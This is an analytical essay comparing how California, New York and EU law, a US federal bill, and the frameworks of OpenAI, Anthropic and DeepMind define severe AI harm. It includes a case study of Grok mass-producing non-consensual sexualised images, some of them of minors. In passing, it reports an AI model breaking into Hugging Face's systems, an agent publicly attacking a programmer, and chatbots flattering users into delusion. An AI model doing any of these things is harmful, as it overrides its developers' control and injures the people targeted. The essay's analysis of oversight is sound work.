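Societal risk is, by definition, about single events. HSE defines it as concern about multiple deaths in a single event, and its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the phrase "large numbers of people being killed in one go". In Rotterdam, the ten or more deaths must result directly from an unusual occurrence.

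The imaginary service has 800 million users, each of whom runs a one-in-a-million risk of grave harm. If that harm is death and the deaths are independent, about 800 people die in separate events, so the F-N curve shows no event with two or more deaths. The service meets the British criterion because no event kills 50 people, and the Dutch rule doesn't apply because none kills ten. If one faulty update killed the same 800 people overnight (an extreme correlated failure), it would be among the worst industrial accidents in history.

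Most of the reasons for the extra weight don't apply to the separate deaths either. These deaths would be spread over many countries, so they would not overwhelm any one hospital or empty a valley. Loss of trust might still apply if people found out about the deaths. The curve also counts only deaths, so if the service made 800 people permanently psychotic instead, they would not appear on it.

British regulators have dealt with a real hazard of this kind, domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of dying from it, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, averaged 1 in 1.51 million in Great Britain. That is low enough to count as broadly acceptable for any one person, but in a population of about 57 million it means nearly 40 deaths a year. A plant at the limit for societal risk, killing 50 people once every 5,000 years, would average one death a century.

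HSE did act on gas. It enforced the rules against landlords who skipped safety checks to save money, often putting young tenants at risk, and it publicised the need for annual checks. It could do so because societal risk is only one part of a wider category, societal concerns, which also covers unfair risks to vulnerable people. That category could include a chatbot that harms lonely teenagers. But it has no numerical criterion, so action on such a harm depends on whether people are concerned about it.

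The British system described in 2001 used exposure limits for chemicals that make workers ill slowly. Where a substance seemed to have a safe level, officials looked for the highest exposure at which studies found no adverse effect, then applied a safety factor to set the limit. They could do this without an accident or a death toll, and without knowing enough to calculate anyone's chance of falling ill. But they needed to know roughly what dose was harmful, and nobody has worked that out for chatbots.

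## What California, the EU and AI companies count as severe harm

California's main law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This threshold is close to the British criterion for chemical plants, but the British regulator also specifies a frequency (1 in 5,000 a year).

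SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also requires all frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines which harms companies have to look for, and a company can comply without measuring a harm that the definition leaves out.

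### SB 53 clause by clause

Suppose a popular chatbot makes 600 of its users psychotic over a year and leaves 60,000 others anxious and short of sleep. Several clauses in California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), would each exclude some or all of this harm.

The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover a companion app that runs on a smaller model, however many users the app has. If the app runs on another company's frontier model, the law's duties apply to the company that trained the model.

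The injuries must be serious, which excludes the 60,000 sleepless people. The 600 people with psychosis might qualify, because the law doesn't define "serious injury". Elsewhere it specifies "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so a lawyer could argue that the unqualified phrase is meant to include psychosis. The threshold counts all deaths and serious injuries equally, so 51 broken spines meet it just as 51 deaths do, but no number of sleepless people would. This resembles the threshold rule that some suffering-focused philosophers favour, with the threshold set at serious injury.

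If the 60,000 people each spent $20,000 on treatment, the total of $1.2 billion would exceed the alternative threshold of $1 billion, but medical bills probably don't count as "damage to, or loss of, property".

The harm must also arise "from a single incident". The 600 psychoses develop in separate conversations over twelve months, so the natural reading is that they are 600 incidents with one victim each. If one faulty update caused them all, someone could argue that its release was the incident, since the law doesn't define "incident" either. That reading would cover some correlated failures, but not a harm that comes from the chatbot's ordinary operation and has no starting date.

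Even then, the harm counts only if the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Flattering a man until he believes he is a prophet is not on this list, and a model that flatters because its training rewarded flattery hasn't escaped anyone's control. If California deleted "single incident" and added psychiatric injury, this clause would still exclude the 600.

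Parts of the reporting duty are narrower. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, a third requires that a catastrophic risk has led to harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only of these four kinds.

According to *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some of these incidents to cases of actual harm. They also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

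California's definition of harm is also unlikely to widen through routine review. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

A defender could reply that this law is about weapons and AI models that escape human control, so it doesn't need to cover other harms. That seems fair, provided that another law covers them.

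### California's law on companion chatbots

Two weeks after SB 53, California enacted SB 243, which has no threshold for casualties or computing power. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). Customer-service bots and most smart speakers are exempt, but a general assistant that people also confide in plausibly counts. The suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot relies on this law.

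An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. Every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break, but it doesn't have to remind adults. This reminder is the law's only rule about how much people use a chatbot, which makes it the law's closest equivalent to the limits on workers' exposure to chemicals.

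From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the data. This combines separate cases into one figure, which SB 53 doesn't allow. But the figure measures the company's actions rather than its users' condition. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users and give one referral to every such user they detect. If one company detects 800 and the other detects 100, the second reports fewer referrals and looks safer. The law also doesn't require a count of users, so referrals can't be converted into a rate, and a person who gets thirty referrals counts thirty times.

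An earlier version of the bill would have revealed more. According to *SB 243*, the California Legislature's analysis of that version, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. They would also have had to undergo regular independent audits. The number of detections depends on the quality of the detector, just as the number of referrals does. The number of times a chatbot brought up suicide would have been more useful, because it measures something the company can change.

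SB 243 also lets anyone who suffers actual harm from a violation sue for their damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 60,000 users each proved one violation and some harm from it, the operator would owe at least $60 million. But a violation means breaking one of the law's specific duties, and none of them prohibits flattering users or keeping them up at night. The only forms of distress the law mentions are suicide and self-harm.

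### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold than California's, at 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, amendments signed in March 2026 replaced it with California's definition. This halved the number of victims required but narrowed the law by requiring the harm to come from a single incident. A model that seriously injured 100 people in 100 separate crimes might have counted under the original wording but almost certainly wouldn't under the new one.

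The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act is also easier to expand. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the state office in charge make rules about additional reporting, and requires the office's annual report to include any changes to the law that it recommends, starting in 2028. The office could use either power to ask companies about distress among users, but it doesn't have to.

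The leading bill in Congress has the same threshold as California's law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of nearly the same kinds as in California's law. It also lists California's four kinds of reportable incident but broadens two of them, so a developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but could still act only on large events. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers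 pushing?* (2026).

The bill would also have licensed evaluators check whether a company reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill doesn't define benefits, so they could presumably include comfort to lonely people. If a chatbot comforted ten million people and made 10,000 others ill in separate conversations, an evaluator could count the comfort but not the illness, because the illness isn't a catastrophic risk under the bill. Counting both or neither would be more consistent.

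As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. That could prevent a state from making frontier developers report mass distress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan issued on 19 November would instead keep more protective state laws. No bill text had followed a week later.

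Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme for "adverse AI incidents", which include serious erosions of civil liberties and of competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. People can lose civil liberties without being physically injured, so the senators evidently don't regard injury as essential to a federal definition of serious AI harm, though their list doesn't include distress.

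### OpenAI's thousands of deaths

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, the thresholds are about 40 and 200 times California's. The earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, referred only to "many individuals".

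The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is a sensible argument about priorities, because a team that guards against engineered pandemics would probably do that job less well if it also had to guard against harms like insomnia.

OpenAI's definition can in one way cover mass suffering more easily than California's, because it doesn't require a single incident. If ChatGPT made 5,600 people acutely psychotic, that could well count as grave injury to thousands. But OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk also passes four other tests. There must be a plausible path to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The outcome must be new in some way compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or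 irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it.

Chatbot-induced psychosis might meet the novelty requirement, because social media in 2021 could make people miserable but couldn't talk privately with each of them about their delusions. The measurability requirement is harder to meet, since nobody has shown which chatbot replies predict a bad outcome.

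The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is the most serious obstacle to counting mass suffering as severe harm. A psychosis that develops over months isn't instantaneous, and the company can usually withdraw a model that causes it. The test makes sense for deciding what to prevent in advance, because a company can undo a bad update, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. But it relies on someone noticing the harm, and slow harms, such as lead poisoning from food, are easy to miss.

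The 2025 framework also dropped persuasion from the capabilities OpenAI tracks. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Goldman and Kahn reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep studying how its models affect emotional well-being, but outside the framework. The tests for emotional reliance that it announced six months later are a weaker check than the framework. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with a dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI has stated no score on the reliance tests that would block a release.

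In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California and EU law. Its definition of systemic risk includes the chance of more than 50 "fatalities", or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, which OpenAI's wording omits. The omission may not matter much, because the document gives these figures as an example of severe harm, not its full extent. But an assessor who used only the figures would not count 600 cases of permanent psychosis.

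In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the reasons were that an upcoming model called Astra may have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks and that another model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

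Anthropic began with almost the same numbers as OpenAI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, "for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The devastation counted only if a model directly caused it and it wouldn't have happened otherwise. Later versions set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research.

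In autumn 2026 Anthropic shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that used the lower Californian figures. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The government would also have to persuade a federal judge, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. There is a decent argument for using a short, definite list of harms to decide whether the state may stop a company from releasing its product, but that argument is weaker for deciding only what a company should measure.

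The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, came closer to covering mass suffering by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, over the course of their interactions with it, and so cause extra harm "at severe scale". That wording allows for gradual effects, and the harm doesn't have to involve deaths or come from a single incident. But the framework puts no number on "severe scale", so an outsider can't tell whether 60,000 anxious people would reach it. The threshold also concerns people misusing a model to manipulate others, whereas a chatbot can keep a lonely man from his friends without anyone intending it to.

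### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths, but the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the models.

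Harm to the chatbot's users fits most of this definition well. It concerns public health, and one flaw reaches everyone who uses the model or an app built on it. No clause requires an incident, so an ongoing condition can qualify. But less advanced chatbots can also flatter people and keep them up at night, so a company could argue that the risk is not "specific" to high-impact capabilities. The best reply is that more capable models remember more and adapt better to each user, which may make them more likely to do these things, though there is still little evidence that it does.

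The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a procedure for applying the Act's definition of systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The Code treats the three parts of the legal definition (high-impact capabilities, a significant market impact and the ability to spread) as essential. It then lists characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, including reach, speed and irreversibility. A large number of users therefore makes a risk more likely to count as systemic, but isn't enough on its own.

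Under the Code, a company first lists the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It has to draw on a set of examples, which include risks to public mental health and to "non-human welfare". The company then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. Those go through the full process of modelling, testing and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

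The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to fully assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to public mental health, but they can skip the full assessment if they conclude that those risks aren't systemic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its approach under the Code, currently addresses only the four compulsory risks.

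The harmful manipulation category could in theory cover some mass distress that is otherwise excluded. The Code's description covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, and mentions multi-turn conversations in which people can't detect the influence. OpenAI focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no severity levels for it, although it sets three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

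The Code's incident rules, by contrast, require a company to report serious harm to even one person's health, mental or physical, if its model led to that harm. A single case of psychosis linked to the model is enough. The EU system therefore covers grave injury to one person and danger to society as a whole, but 60,000 cases of moderate anxiety could easily fall under neither. None of those people is seriously harmed, and the company decides whether the combined harm is a systemic risk.

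### The fight over the Code's list

The compulsory list in the first draft, from November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to assess, along with other threats to fundamental rights and to society.

Civil society groups objected strongly to making the assessment of risks to people's rights optional. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, argued that companies would then have little reason to do it. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because the Code did nothing to protect access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that making such assessments voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic, since the Act itself names fundamental rights and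 society as a whole. The final Code partly addressed these objections by requiring companies to consider the wider set of examples, but the compulsory list stayed at four risks.

These groups were mainly defending rights and democracy, but their objection also applies to public mental health, perhaps more strongly. If a company finds evidence of mass distress among its users, plaintiffs could use that evidence against it in court. A company that can choose whether to investigate therefore has a reason not to.

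One argument for a short list is that a full assessment under the Code takes specialists, tests and a written justification for each risk, so a company that had to produce fifteen might do them all badly. Another is that developers understand some of the four listed risks better than they understand mass suffering. They can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but no accepted test predicts how a million people will feel after a year. This second argument is less convincing because the Code also makes companies assess harmful manipulation, which OpenAI has no settled way of assessing either.

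A better argument is that a model's developer is often the wrong party to assess this harm, because whether a chatbot makes people dependent is partly up to whoever designs the app, chooses its personality and sends the notifications. Other EU rules apply to those choices. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and its preamble says this includes harms "accumulated over time". The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on public health and on people's physical and mental well-being.

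So European law already recognises both accumulated harm and mental well-being. But the ban covers only manipulation or deception, and a chatbot can also harm people with sincere-sounding sympathy. The platform rules apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, and chatbots don't automatically qualify. The argument about the wrong party is also weak for companies like OpenAI, which both train the model and run the app.

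### The definitions compared

In this table, "suffering" includes mental health and distress but not physical injury as such.

| Framework | Unit of harm | Threshold | Can separate cases be added together? | Is suffering named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | No |
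| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | No |
| SB 243 (California) | Breaches of duty, and crisis referrals | None | Yes, referrals are totalled each year | Only suicidal ideation and self-harm |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Deaths and grave injuries, or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not ruled out, but the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | No |
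| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Deaths, or property losses (as examples) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Not under the numerical test | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Deaths, or economic damage | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars (as examples) | Not stated | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025), on manipulation | Extra harm from changed beliefs and behaviour | "Severe scale", with no number | Not stated | No |
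| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, systemic risk | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Significant impact on the EU market, with no number | Yes | Yes, public mental health and non-human welfare are examples |
| EU Code of Practice, incident reports on health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | One person | No, the threshold applies to each person | Yes, serious harm to mental health |

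## Grok's sexualised images and a test of incident-reporting rules

In the weeks around New Year 2026, as California's SB 53 was taking effect, users of the social media platform X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's holiday photo, tag Grok's account and ask it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

The requests surged after Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

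### Counting images and people

The Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualised pictures of women. Its reporters took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find those that showed women and another to classify those as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, got a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised and estimated from this that about three million of 4.6 million images were, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH included men and children, covered two more days and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

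Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). This figure is an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, though some later accounts call it the peak rate. The Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour across all nine days, so the busiest hours were probably well above 6,700. On the day Oh studied, the other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

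An early estimate by the detection company Copyleaks was far lower, at roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called the estimate conservative, and it covered only the images the company observed on the first day of the surge.

None of the larger estimates establishes how many of the people shown had consented. Some users did ask for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that when people tagged Grok in a reply, 97.5% of them were replying to someone else's post. (That figure covers every kind of request to Grok, not only those for images.)

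The number of victims is even less certain, because one person can appear in many images. Conger and colleagues mention an older deepfake website that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At the same ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, since that website hosted videos and Grok's users mostly targeted ordinary people (public figures appeared in only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected).

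CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud's sample, mostly from the week before the surge, gave a lower rate. An AI model judged that 2% of those 20,000 images showed someone aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of that subset found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Neither sample includes what people made privately. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, found that people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

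### What the company and the regulators did

On 8 January, X began allowing only users who paid for certain features to request images from the Grok account, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, X said the account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website.

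In early February, Reuters found that Grok still sexualised photographs even when users warned that the subjects did not consent, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). Virginia state investigators reported similar results from a test account in November, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

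Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has made no findings yet (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It could fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Two weeks after Ofcom opened its case, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

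That law, the Digital Services Act, already required X to assess such risks every year. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Such material is among the categories of harm best established in law, which suggests that a new category for suffering may not be enough, since a company that decides which of its products to assess can leave out the relevant one.

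On 2 December 2026 the EU also banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual or intimate images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban applies regardless of the number of victims.

On 23 November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They allege that the company misled consumers about Grok's safety and failed to put adequate safeguards in place. More than a dozen individuals have also sued, including the British member of parliament Jess Asato. SpaceX denies her claims and argues that an obviously fictitious image can't breach anyone's right to privacy.

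### What one image does

On New Year's Day a 23-year-old student, whom The Star calls Maddie, found that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her with her boyfriend in a bar. The first had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She said she felt "hopeless, helpless and just disgusted". She and her friends reported the images, but X never answered and the images stayed up.

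Maddie knew the pictures were fake, and presumably so did most people who saw them. Her distress didn't depend on anyone believing they were real. That weakens SpaceX's argument as a claim about harm, however a court rules on it as a claim about privacy.

Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotic pictures of herself, told the same reporters that blocking Grok did nothing and that she couldn't leave X because her work depends on it. One user who knew she had survived cancer asked Grok to make her bald.

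Research on victims mostly predates Grok and largely concerns real intimate images shared without consent. Samantha Bates (2017) interviewed women whose images had been shared this way and found anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. Clare McGlynn and colleagues (2021), in *"It's Torture for the Soul"*, interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Many described the harm as constant, because they could never be sure that an image was gone or who had seen it. People who agree to such interviews are probably worse affected than the average victim, so the studies show how severe the harm can be but not how common such severe harm is. A woman who never sees a bikini picture made of her may not suffer from it, though it still wrongs her.

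This makes the Grok images very different from an AI feature that irritates a billion people for five seconds a day. We can see what was wrong with Maddie's picture without adding up the victims. Even Taurek, who refused to add up different people's suffering, could say that her objection to the picture is stronger than the stranger's wish to have it. The case is therefore poor evidence that mass suffering has a moral weight of its own, because one such image would have been just as wrong if Grok had made no others.

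The number of images still matters for deciding what to investigate first and how urgently. It also creates some harm of its own, because complaints can overwhelm moderators, and women who have not been targeted may stop posting photographs after seeing what happens to others.

### Ten incidents and eight steps

Incident-reporting rules have trouble with such cases because they mostly look at one incident at a time. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then tried it on ten cases, including the Grok images and distress among chatbot users. The procedure has eight steps:

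1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many do for military uses?
3. Is it an emergency that needs escalation before anyone is hurt? These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and loss of control by the developer.
4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents within a set period? If so, assess them all as one.
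5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

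The procedure escalated five of the ten cases: Grok, the distressed chatbot users, a state-sponsored hacking campaign and two Russian propaganda operations. Two cases led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens, and in the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. The procedure discarded the other three: an alleged poison plot with no confirmed role for AI, a military targeting system, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

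The result for Grok depended on step 4. An assessor who looked at Maddie's picture alone would find no emergency at step 3 and only moderate harm at step 5. But one feature of one system produced the pictures within a few weeks, so under step 4 they count as a single incident with a very large number of victims. The conversations of distressed chatbot users passed the test for the same reason.

This grouping would also settle the argument over whether 600 psychoses in separate conversations count as one incident under California's law. Gomez and colleagues borrowed the idea from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs computer failures at banks and other financial firms. DORA requires firms to combine related failures with the same root cause. Without that rule, a bank whose faulty update locked out 2,000 customers a day for sixty days could treat the lockouts as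 sixty small problems instead of one problem that caused 120,000 lockouts.

The test is fairly weak evidence that the procedure works in general. Gomez and colleagues applied their own procedure to ten cases they had chosen themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. *AI Harmonics* cites research which found that even curators of the same incident database often disagree about how severe an incident was.

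### Level 3 or level 4

The paper also contradicts itself on whether the Grok case reaches level 4, the level of harm required to escalate at step 5. Gomez and colleagues write in one place that a single Grok image might score 2 or 3 but that the pattern across millions reaches 4 or 5. Elsewhere they write that neither the Grok case nor the chatbot case reached level 4 in any category when they applied the scale's own descriptions. Both cases scored 3 in several categories.

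The most likely explanation is that they used overall judgement for the first statement and the written scale for the second. If so, the procedure escalated these two incidents because the assessors could see they were serious. An assessor who followed the scale literally would have stopped both at step 5 and probably issued an alert.

Gomez and colleagues took their harm categories from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the one that Saeri and colleagues gave to their experts, has no column for psychological distress, so an assessor has to fit the Grok images into other columns:

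| Column | Level 3 | Level 4 | Plausible score for the Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence, affecting thousands | Large-scale coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | 3 |
| Civil rights | Major or widespread violations, affecting thousands | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | 3, arguably 4 |
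| Privacy | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million | 3, if an altered photo counts as a breach |

In the privacy column, the same harm moves up a level when it affects more people, but in the toxic content column, harassment scores above level 3 only if it becomes a coordinated attack or radicalisation. Grok's users were mostly strangers acting separately, so harassment of ten million women would still score 3.

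The scale's instructions tell assessors to use the highest single level when an incident causes several kinds of harm, so an incident at level 3 in three columns is still level 3. Gomez and colleagues regard this as a gap, but adding the columns together would not fix it well. The three scores reflect much the same humiliation, so a sum would count it three times. The levels are also far apart. Each middle level in the financial column covers a hundredfold range, so three separate losses of $30 million make $90 million, which is still level 3. Distress can reach level 4 only if the scale has a column that measures it.

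Only a few forms of intangible harm can reach the top of the scale. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert survey, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like the collapse of democratic norms or privacy across a civilisation. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

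The list of 24 risks covers both cases that Gomez and colleagues had trouble scoring. Sexual imagery comes under fraud and targeted manipulation, and emotional dependence on chatbots comes under overreliance. But the survey had no category for the distress these cause.

### Harm with no starting date

Grouping works well for Grok because the surge had a clear start. The number of images rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, which any sensible monitoring system would have detected. Distress among chatbot users may not rise so suddenly. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents, leaves out the effects of AI companions on human relationships because they rarely show up as individual incidents.

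Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a standing condition. Their own procedure doesn't work for it, because a harm that is always present and always international passes the cross-border step every day. Officials will soon ignore escalations that happen every day, but if the harm is never escalated, it stays invisible.

They suggest a different trigger for standing conditions, set up in three stages. First, companies and regulators agree on categories, so that one company's "emotional reliance" can be compared with another's "disempowerment". Second, companies measure these categories continuously instead of publishing a figure once. Third, regulators set limits, and companies must report when a rate rises suddenly above its baseline, keeps rising over a set period or crosses a fixed threshold.

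The paper's use of OpenAI's figures shows why categories of harm have to be defined before the harms are counted. It describes about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", but OpenAI's 0.07% covered only psychosis and mania. A separate figure of 0.15% covered users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because the two groups may overlap, together they make up between 0.15% and 0.22% of users, or 1.2 to 1.8 million of 800 million. If a regulator recorded 500,000 as the baseline for all three problems and then measured them properly, distress would appear to have more than doubled although no user's condition had changed.

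### Precedents in finance

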